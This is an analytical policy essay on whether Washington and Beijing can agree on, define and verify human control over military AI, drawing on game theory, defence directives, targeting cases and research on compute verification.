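The two games differ only in the top two rows. A government in a stag hunt would rather that both sides kept control than be the only one to delegate, while in a prisoner's dilemma the order is the opposite.

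In the stag hunt, a government's best choice depends on *p*, the probability that its rival keeps control. The expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* for keeping control and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* for delegating. The two are equal when *p* is 50%, and keeping control is better above that. A government that is 80% sure its rival will keep control expects 3.4 from keeping control and 2.8 from delegating. One that is only 30% sure expects 1.9 and 2.3, so it delegates, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

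So governments in a stag hunt need reassurance more than punishment. The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. If keeping control alone were worth 0 instead of 1, a government would have to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would keep control too.

A promise can provide some of this reassurance, but it doesn't prove anything by itself. A government that planned to delegate would make the same promise as an honest one, because it would get 3 instead of 2 if its rival kept control. The promise is believable because a government that expects its rival to keep control has no reason to break it, since delegating would give it 3 instead of 4.

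In the prisoner's dilemma, if *p* is the probability that the rival keeps control, keeping control is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and delegating is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Delegating is worth one point more whatever the value of *p*, so both sides delegate and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping control. A promise to keep control doesn't change this in a single round, but the calculation can change if the two sides face each other repeatedly and might catch each other cheating.

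### Which game fits which weapons

Nuclear launch looks more like a stag hunt. Delegating the decision to AI would save a country a few minutes, but a country with missiles on submarines or mobile launchers can strike back after an attack, so it has little need for the extra time. It would also run a constant risk of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Being the only side to delegate is therefore worse than both sides keeping humans in control. Yet a government that thought its rival had automated launches might fear an attack too fast for humans to answer, and might automate in response.

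Government statements are consistent with this. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own. The centre suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for agreement than other AI or nuclear issues. But the promise may be easy to make because few governments were tempted to delegate launch decisions in the first place.

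The strongest objection is that delegating nuclear launch to machines could be useful as a threat. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because humans had less control over them. If a government valued that advantage enough, the choice to automate launch would become a prisoner's dilemma. But the threat works only if the rival knows about the automation, and the rival can then copy it. Both sides would have machines that could start a war by mistake, and neither would have an advantage.

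Countries that fear losing their weapons in a surprise attack are also harder to persuade to keep those weapons under human control. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so keeping human control while the other side automates may look worse to Beijing than to Washington. If so, Beijing would need more reassurance before it preferred to keep control.

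Fast battlefield systems are closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If 40 drones will reach a warship in two minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the ship can fire at only 12 of them. Automatic guns could engage all 40, so a navy would like to be the only one with such guns, and would need them even more if its rival had them. Errors also usually do less harm than in nuclear war, and humans make them too, as when people decided to shoot down the Korean airliner in 1983. Lonergan points out that recent fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East has highlighted what AI offers armed forces, which probably makes delegating decisions to machines more tempting.

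Which game applies depends on more than the type of weapon. Governments usually take days or weeks to decide on an air campaign, so requiring a human decision would put them at almost no disadvantage, and a mistaken campaign against a nuclear power could be catastrophic. That resembles a stag hunt. Individual strikes within the campaign may have to happen in seconds, which is more like a prisoner's dilemma. Of the versions Bessent gave after Shenzhen, a rule that no major operation starts without a human would therefore be much easier to keep than one that requires a human in every military decision.

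### When governments don't know which game they are in

This analysis assumes that governments know what each outcome is worth to them and to their rival. But nobody knows how often a new military system will fail in war or how much its speed will matter. A government can also misjudge its rival, so two governments that both want to keep control may still fail to do so.

Suppose Washington values the outcomes as in the stag hunt, but thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma and will certainly delegate. Washington also thinks that if Beijing sees a stag hunt, it is only 60% likely to keep control, because Beijing has its own doubts about Washington. Washington therefore puts the chance that Beijing keeps control at 70% of 60%, or 42%. This is below the threshold, so Washington delegates. If Beijing reasons the same way, both sides delegate, although each would have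 kept control if it had trusted the other.

The best reply is that both games rank mutual control above mutual delegation, so the two governments gain from talking even if they are unsure which game they are in. For example, they could compare how their systems have failed, which would help each understand what the other fears. Talking would be less useful if they also disagreed about what counts as delegation, and the line between control and delegation is easy to blur. Perry World House argues that AI's military effects come through organisations more than through any one model. An army could leave its officers formally in charge but, over several years, shorten the time for review and promote those who approve recommendations quickly. It would have delegated the decision without anyone choosing to, and its government could still promise human control in good faith.

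## Do Washington and Beijing mean the same thing by human control?

Washington and Beijing probably don't mean the same thing by human control. The main American text focuses on whether people can exercise judgment when they use a weapon, while the Chinese texts focus more on whether people can stop it. Neither side's texts rule out weapons that pick their own targets, nor do they limit software that recommends targets to an officer. The two governments could therefore make the same promise, keep it as each understands it, and still accuse each other of breaking it.

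### The American standard

American policy rests on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon has used that phrase since 2012, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "fielding" but does not specify which levels are appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for leaving such ambiguities in place when it revised the directive.

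A vague standard has a reasonable case behind it, because the judgment people can exercise depends on the situation. A pilot with one bomb and one bridge can weigh that strike, but a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles can only decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic guns. A rule strict enough for the pilot would leave the ship defenceless, and one loose enough for the ship would barely constrain the pilot. However, this flexibility means an outsider can rarely show that a given level of judgment was too low.

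The directive is much more precise about the approval process. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including guns and missiles that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon.

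It also doesn't apply to mines or autonomous cyber operations. And it doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out.

Beijing may be dealing with an American standard that is about to change. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a quick rewrite could shorten testing and curtail the judgment of commanders and operators. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*,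 argues for a more modest update. The new version was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but none appears to be public.

### The Chinese standard

China has published no counterpart to the directive. China's definitions come from diplomatic papers written to show other governments what it thinks all states should do. They are not orders to officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

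China's 2021 position paper called on states to keep weapons under human control at all times, ensure that people can suspend them at any moment, and treat humans as ultimately responsible. It also urged major countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The White House's summary of the 2024 Lima meeting used nearly the same words, so China may well have contributed the vaguer of the two Lima sentences.

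A working paper that China submitted to the UN weapons talks in 2022 is more specific. It separates acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, and gives the unacceptable ones five features:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
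- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable. A landmine has four. It kills whoever steps on it, with nobody in control and no way to call it off, but it doesn't learn. Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. It attacks only radars and doesn't learn, so it doesn't count either. The Phalanx gun on American warships can fire at incoming missiles automatically, but its crew can switch it off. No general would want a weapon that couldn't be called off and changed in ways its owners couldn't predict, so China would give up very little by banning weapons with all five features.

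The acceptable category is the more demanding part of the paper. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time and its use must comply with the laws of war. If China held itself to this standard, it would have to give up the original Harpy, which operators cannot recall after launch. But the paper leaves open what should happen to weapons that fit neither category, which include most of the hard cases.

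| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Chinese papers (2021 and 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| What people must keep | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Human control at all times |
| Stopping a weapon in use | Clear procedures for deactivation, and a way to disengage AI that misbehaves | People can suspend the weapon at any time |
| Weapons the text rules out | None by type, though many autonomous weapons need senior approval | Only those with all five features |
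| Software that recommends targets | Outside the directive unless it is part of a weapon | Not addressed |
| Who must follow it | The Pentagon | Nobody, since these are proposals to other states |

In practice, a person can exercise judgment without having control, for example by studying good intelligence before launching a missile that nobody can call back. Someone watching a swarm with a finger on the stop button has control, but may have used no judgment about any of its targets. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that Chinese experts have begun to spell out what they mean by "meaningful human control", while the phrase is absent from American usage.

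### A drone swarm under both standards

Suppose an officer releases 30 small armed drones during a fight over an island. The drones are set to spend the next hour finding and destroying mobile air-defence radars inside a 20-kilometre square. They share sensor data, divide the radars among themselves and strike without further human approval.

Under the American directive, the swarm is an autonomous weapon because the officer named a type of target, and a type is not a "specific target group". It would therefore need senior approval before development and before use. Reviewers could reasonably approve it, because the officer chose the place, the time and the kind of target, and the drones must stop or ask for new instructions if they can't stay within those limits.

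A small change in the orders would remove the need for senior officials' approval. If engineers built the swarm so that it could attack only a particular column of vehicles that an officer had picked out, it would be semi-autonomous, even though the drones would still work out which vehicle to hit first and when to fire.

The swarm doesn't meet the Chinese criteria for an unacceptable weapon, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. It is acceptable while the radio link works, because the officer can call the drones back. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can suspend them, and the swarm fits neither category. Armies want drones that choose their own targets partly because jamming makes remote control unreliable, so the Chinese paper is least clear about the situation in which a swarm would be most useful.

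The Shenzhen wording bars AI from being "autonomous for major military actions". A person was involved here, since an officer released the drones, but it's hard to tell whether the action was major. The officer may see 30 cheap drones and an hour's work. The other side may see the loss of its coastal radars, which often comes just before a large air attack, and respond as if one had begun. A definition of "major" based on the number of weapons would miss this. One based on the rival's likely reaction would be more useful for preventing a war, but much harder to write.

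### Approving targets in seconds

Decision-support systems fall outside both standards more easily. The American directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, and it treats the strike as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target. The Chinese criteria don't apply either, because a list of targets doesn't kill anyone and a person intervenes before the strike. So an army could use software to draw up hundreds of targets a day, and both governments could call it human control as long as somebody approved each one.

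The most detailed account of how human control can fail comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied this, saying that Lavender was a database and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. But nothing in the American or Chinese texts would forbid the practice the officers described.

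An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each name in a list of 100 finishes in 33 minutes. At half an hour per name, which is not long for reading intercepts and watching footage, the list takes 50 hours. Commanders buy these systems for speed, so there will always be pressure towards the faster review. If ten of the names are errors, an analyst working at that pace is unlikely to find many of them.

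How far people defer to machines may depend on how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little deferred too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. These results, and the lower automation bias that researchers found at the US Military Academy, suggest that training helps. Neither experiment tested people under the workload of a targeting cell that has to approve a hundred names in a shift.

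The Pentagon seems aware of the problem. Its latest targeting doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. International talks have paid less attention to it. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* observes that those talks focus on battlefield weapons and the laws of war, and noticeably less on the nuclear risks of decision-support networks.

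CSIS suggests closing the gap by treating the whole kill chain, from the sensor to the strike, as a single weapon system. Reviewers would then have to examine the software that builds the target list together with the missile. But almost every modern strike uses some software, so a definition that broad could overwhelm reviewers or tempt them to approve everything.

### What the two militaries are building

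American plans are moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a targeting doctrine that describes a shift from systems in which a human starts an action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries the report by Bloomberg, which reviewed the document. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future, but China's planners have to prepare for the future the chapter describes.

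The Pentagon also wants fewer outside limits on how it uses AI. Early in 2026 it adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

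The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected governments should decide how armed forces fight, and that a commander can't depend on software whose maker may object to a mission. The best reply is that "lawful" is a weak limit, because American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons as such and the Pentagon writes the directive that governs them. For Beijing, the episode shows that Washington fought to keep the option of fully autonomous weapons open, though not that it was about to use Anthropic's models in one.

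On 30 September 2026, five days after the White House published its fact sheet on the AI dialogue with China, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command, led by a four-star officer, would develop and supply drones and other robotic systems for all the armed forces, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component.

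The command is still only a plan. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth's memo asks for a pathway to it by October 2027, that its commander would need Senate confirmation, and that some of the powers he described may require legislation. But the US Army already has orders to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on 2 December, 12 days after Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement, that the project's leaders had issued new guidance.

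All of this would be consistent with a promise that a human must launch every major operation. But it would be very hard to reconcile with the broadest version Bessent gave, in which humans take part in any military decision that AI makes. If Washington meant that version, it would have to redesign much of what the new command is supposed to buy.

The Chinese side is harder to assess. Kania (2020) reviewed Chinese weapons that their makers advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" and found that they built on existing strengths in drones and missiles, but warned that outsiders can't easily judge their sophistication. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China sees AI as central to its military power, and described obstacles to the PLA's ambitions. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, counted 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in Chinese military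 purchasing records from 2020. They noted that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, while military laboratories were working on AI for target recognition and fire control.

Chinese work on AI-assisted command has since become more ambitious. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. University researchers have reasons to exaggerate, and a fast simulation is not a working command system. Still, the claim fits what Kitsch Liao told VOA, that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key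 one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

In June China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control. Chen's article doesn't necessarily contradict him, since an army can use AI heavily and still keep people in charge. But diplomats write China's definitions, and no public document connects those definitions to what the PLA buys. The American directive at least binds the people who buy the weapons.

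Strategists in both countries have worried about fighting that moves too fast for human control, which Chinese scholars have called a battlefield "singularity" and Americans have called "hyperwar" (CNAS, 2021). Neither side wants to be slower if that happens. CNAS (2022) described distrust on both sides, and noted that the two countries kept human decisions in nuclear command but not in the automatic defences of ships that might meet in a naval confrontation. A promise about nuclear launch would not slow an exchange of fire between two such ships.

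### Attempts at a shared definition

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese security experts. The participants found they needed to clarify what each side meant by common terms, so each team wrote its own glossary, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The separate glossaries help each side see where their definitions differ, but don't resolve those differences. By October 2025, the teams had not finalized a joint glossary, according to Modern Diplomacy.

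In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, two members of the dialogue published proposals together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Otherwise, she argued, a country could mistake runaway software for an ordered attack, a risk the incident channel is also meant to reduce. Her proposal covers autonomous cyber operations, which the American directive does not.

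Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI must never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and called for protecting energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a common definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries couldn't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy, which the swarm shows is already possible.

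Jiang also suggested a military hotline for AI incidents, because two automated cyber defences could escalate against each other before any human noticed. It would be specifically for the armed forces, unlike the channel the two governments announced that month. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has doubts about military hotlines with China. She points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. In a cyber exchange that lasts minutes, such a hotline would help only with the aftermath. Sisson's limit has the advantage that it would work before an incident and doesn't depend on anyone answering a call.

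Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. They could be hard to negotiate, because a precise definition would make each side reveal which of its weapons meet it, and both want to keep that secret. The two sides could avoid this by discussing hypothetical cases. Each could write down whether a swarm that loses its radio link is under human control, or whether 20 seconds is enough to approve a strike, and then compare answers. They would learn how much their views differ before an accident occurs, without disclosing any real system.

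## Could either side check that the other keeps its word?

With today's methods, neither government could reliably check most promises about human control, because control depends on software settings and on how officers behave, and an inspector can see little of either. A promise that each side would gain by secretly breaking can last only if there is some chance of exposure, though that chance can be fairly small. Checks aren't needed when neither side would gain by cheating.

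### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators worried that a Soviet factory making permitted missiles could also make banned ones. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes the solution, a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The sensor relied on a physical difference between the missiles that nobody could change quickly.

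Inspecting an armed drone's hardware often would not show whether it needs human approval to strike. Suppose a drone has a camera, a computer, a radio and a warhead. In one mode, its software finds a radar, sends a picture to an officer and waits for approval. In another, it finds the radar and strikes without waiting. The difference may be a single software setting. An inspector could ask to read the code, but would also need proof that the same code runs on this drone and on thousands of others in storage. Even then, an update could change all of them the following night.

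A physical examination could still show that a drone has no radio and so must act without human approval after launch. Finding a radio wouldn't prove that the drone waits for approval, because the software can ignore it. Finding a mode that works without the radio wouldn't prove bad faith either, since any army that expects jamming has reason to build one.

Human oversight is no easier to inspect. If an officer approves a hundred targets in half an hour, the records will list a hundred human decisions. Only someone who watched the officer work, or who knew how often the officer rejected a target, could judge whether those decisions involved much thought.

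### Checks that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse to let arms inspectors go wherever they like because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. In their view, this is why rivals spend heavily on weapons to reach a balance that they could have agreed on for much less. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but unrestricted inspections could remove that fear.

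In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches and can respond by building up its own forces or going to war. The first state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. An agreement lasts only if monitoring is likely enough to expose cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up than honour the deal. If proving compliance takes more access than the monitored state can safely give, no agreement is possible. They find similar results when both sides can arm.

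Governments can do without inspections if their own intelligence can detect cheating, as it could with the battleships limited by naval treaties between the world wars. Otherwise they need inspections that reveal little besides compliance. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing else, rivals could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

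Iraq shows how badly inspections can go wrong. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

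Nuclear command would be similarly hard to verify. To confirm that a human decides on a launch, inspectors would have to trace a warning from the satellite to the leader's order and see each point at which software acts. Anyone who knew that path would also know where to disrupt it. Beijing would have particular reason to refuse such inspections because its arsenal is smaller. Human control over nuclear launches is the only military promise that both governments have published, and it is one of the hardest to inspect.

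### Telling military from civilian technology

Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why with two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. When it is low, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

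They examined 24 weapon technologies and counted some more than once because their properties changed over time, which gave 29 cases. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements, some relying only on satellites and other intelligence | Warships and tanks: agreements that relied on intelligence or on restricted inspections |
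| Military use hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since 1970: no arms control agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone". Biotechnology has been in it since the 1950s. Governments did ban biological weapons, but the ban has serious verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons show how talks fail in the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections could disclose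 too much.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any evidence of its purpose buried in the code, and it will spread into so many systems that access to the code could expose secrets about other systems. A sceptical article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, so treating it as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error.

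The forecast is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which describes much of military AI, so their cases don't directly test the forecast. Their theory is also about telling military technology from civilian, and a promise of human control requires a different check. Even if both governments admit that a drone is military, an inspector still has to find out whether anyone approves its strikes, which is probably even harder than telling a military drone from a civilian one. Human control may be easier to check for a major operation, since an air campaign takes thousands of people days to prepare and a machine could hardly start one unnoticed.

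Perry World House thinks people often overstate the obstacles that are specific to new technology. Armed forces absorb AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that change over years rather than months. Much of the technology comes from private companies, so its standards and testing practices are already partly public and easier to cite in an agreement than those of a classified programme. This is a good answer to the worry that any agreement would soon be out of date, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding out what an army has loaded onto its drones.

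### How likely detection has to be

A check can miss some violations and still work if it makes cheating too risky to be worthwhile. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which each government does best when it alone delegates, shows how good a check needs to be.

Suppose the two governments play that game every year. Each keeps humans in control until it catches the other delegating, and from then on both delegate for good. If one delegates in secret, the other finds out with probability *q* that year. Let *T* be the yearly payoff for cheating, *R* the payoff when both keep control, *P* the payoff when both delegate, and *d* the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year.

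Cheating for one year gains *T* − *R*. If the rival finds out, the cheater loses *R* − *P* in every later year, and those losses are worth *d*(*R* − *P*) / (1 − *d*) today. Keeping the promise pays when the chance of being caught times that loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − *d*) / (*d*(*R* − *P*)).

The threshold is the same for a government that plans to cheat every year until its rival finds out. With the earlier payoffs (*T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 2) and *d* = 0.9, the gain is 1 and the later losses are worth 9, so *q* must be at least one in nine. At those odds, a cheater would go undetected for nine years on average, but the risk of being caught would still be enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile.

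The threshold for *q* rises quickly if cheating is worth more. If secret automation could win a war outright, so that *T* is 9, the gain from cheating is 6 and *q* has to be at least 67%. The threshold also depends on how much the governments care about the future, as the table shows.

| Weight on next year (*d*) | Detection needed if *T* = 4 | Detection needed if *T* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 32% |
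| 0.9 | 11% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 25% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| 0.5 | 100% | Even certain detection is not enough |

The weight each government puts on the future depends on its patience and on how likely the relationship is to last. If both expected a war over Taiwan within months, neither would care much about losing the other's cooperation in five years, and a check that worked in calm times would stop working. This is a reason to agree on limits before a crisis, but those limits would be weakest during one.

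The calculation relies on several assumptions that make the promise look easier to keep. It assumes that payoffs stay the same every year, but a new weapon could suddenly raise *T*. It treats evidence of cheating as conclusive, but evidence about software and officers' judgment would nearly always be open to dispute. It also assumes that the wronged government stops cooperating for good. If that government would return to the agreement after a few years, the cheater would lose less, and the check would have to be better to deter cheating.

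It also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm. If there is a 5% chance each year that a mistaken accusation ends an agreement both sides are keeping, staying honest is worth less, and with *T* = 4 and *d* = 0.9 the threshold rises from 11% to 21%. In Coe and Vaynman's model, frequent false alarms also make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may still face punishment.

Washington would probably find it harder than Beijing to catch the other side breaking its word. Beijing can read the Pentagon's directive, follow debates in Congress and learn about the Pentagon's unannounced targeting doctrine from the American press. Washington has to rely more on intelligence, purchasing records and Chinese diplomatic papers. Coe and Vaynman found a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when American officials believed their country's openness put them at a disadvantage. That led Washington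 to favour inspections and Moscow to resist them, and Washington and Beijing could easily end up in the same positions.

### Logs, demonstrations and command procedures

One possible check is a log. Each army would record every target its software recommended, what the officer saw and decided, and how long the decision took. Every day it would compute a fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and send it to the other side. The fingerprint alone reveals nothing useful. After a disputed strike, the army would show its rival the relevant entries, and the rival could confirm that nobody had edited them since the fingerprint was sent.

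This would catch later tampering but not a record that was false from the start, such as when software logs an approval that no officer gave. The rival could look for strikes missing from the logs, but only after those strikes had hit something. Opening the logs would also reveal how quickly the army chooses targets and what its sensors can see, so the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe would apply here too.

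Researchers have proposed something similar for data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, so that both sides could trust the record. Using the device in a military targeting centre would mean connecting a classified network to equipment that a rival had helped to vet, which few armed forces would accept.

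Demonstrations would give away less. An army could invite the other side's officers to watch a drone find a target, request approval and hold fire when none came. This would prove that the drone can wait for a person's approval, but not that it will in war, because the host would choose the software used in the demonstration. But the visitors would learn what their hosts mean by human control, and the two sides could use published testing standards so neither would have to explain a secret system.

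The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each plans to apply and enforce human control in its command procedures. It suggests starting with a formal commitment and holding technical talks on automated "firebreaks", presumably points at which a system would have to stop before a crisis could escalate further. An article in War on the Rocks, an American online security magazine, warns that even if every nuclear state promised human control, there would be "no simple way to verify these commitments".

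Talks could still make cheating riskier. If Beijing said that at least two people must confirm a missile warning before it reaches the leadership, American intelligence agencies could test that claim. A single intercepted order that bypassed those people would contradict it, whereas a general assurance of human control is much harder to disprove.

### What chips can show

Most of the recent technical work on checking AI agreements concerns data centres. In Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the scope is rules on computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

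- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think states could eventually become confident in these methods used together, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been rigorously tested. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, though it is unclear how well they would work against a state that demands loyalty.

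Researchers have now tested some of the sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports an attempt to detect hidden training (building a model) on a chip whose operator claimed only to be running a finished model or leaving the chip idle. A clamp on the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the current's pattern during permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 hidden bursts of training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

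That is a strong result for a single chip. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate held across a data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 1,000 false alarms an hour and would need a way to combine or filter them. If the operator corrupts the recording of permitted work that the method relies on, the monitor can also miss hidden training without giving any sign that something is wrong. Kimpson did not test an operator who keeps adapting to the detector. In two studies earlier in 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and the other by Rahman and Tajdari, classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate under ordinary conditions but did much worse against some disguises they had not encountered before.

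Measuring how much computing took place is harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the chip's capacity for the declared type of work. The figure is so high because the energy needed for each operation varies, and the operator controls many of the causes. It fell to 5.9% if inspectors could also rerun the declared work and the operator accepted other restrictions. This suggests that sensors work best when the monitored party cooperates, which again raises the question of how much access it would allow.

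Chips can also be used to verify what software they are running, a technique called attestation that cloud companies already sell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares that commercial version with one that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chip, and finds the gap substantial but narrowing. Attestation would be especially hard on a drone, because the army that might want to cheat would own the chip and could take it apart.

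None of these tests involved a weapon or an officer's decision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets autonomous weapons aside as a separate subject for international agreements. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their methods might support, such as limits on the models, data and code in large data centres. But a drone's computer is far too small for methods that look for thousands of chips. Checks on data centres might one day show that neither side was secretly training a forbidden model, but they would not show whether a person approved a strike.

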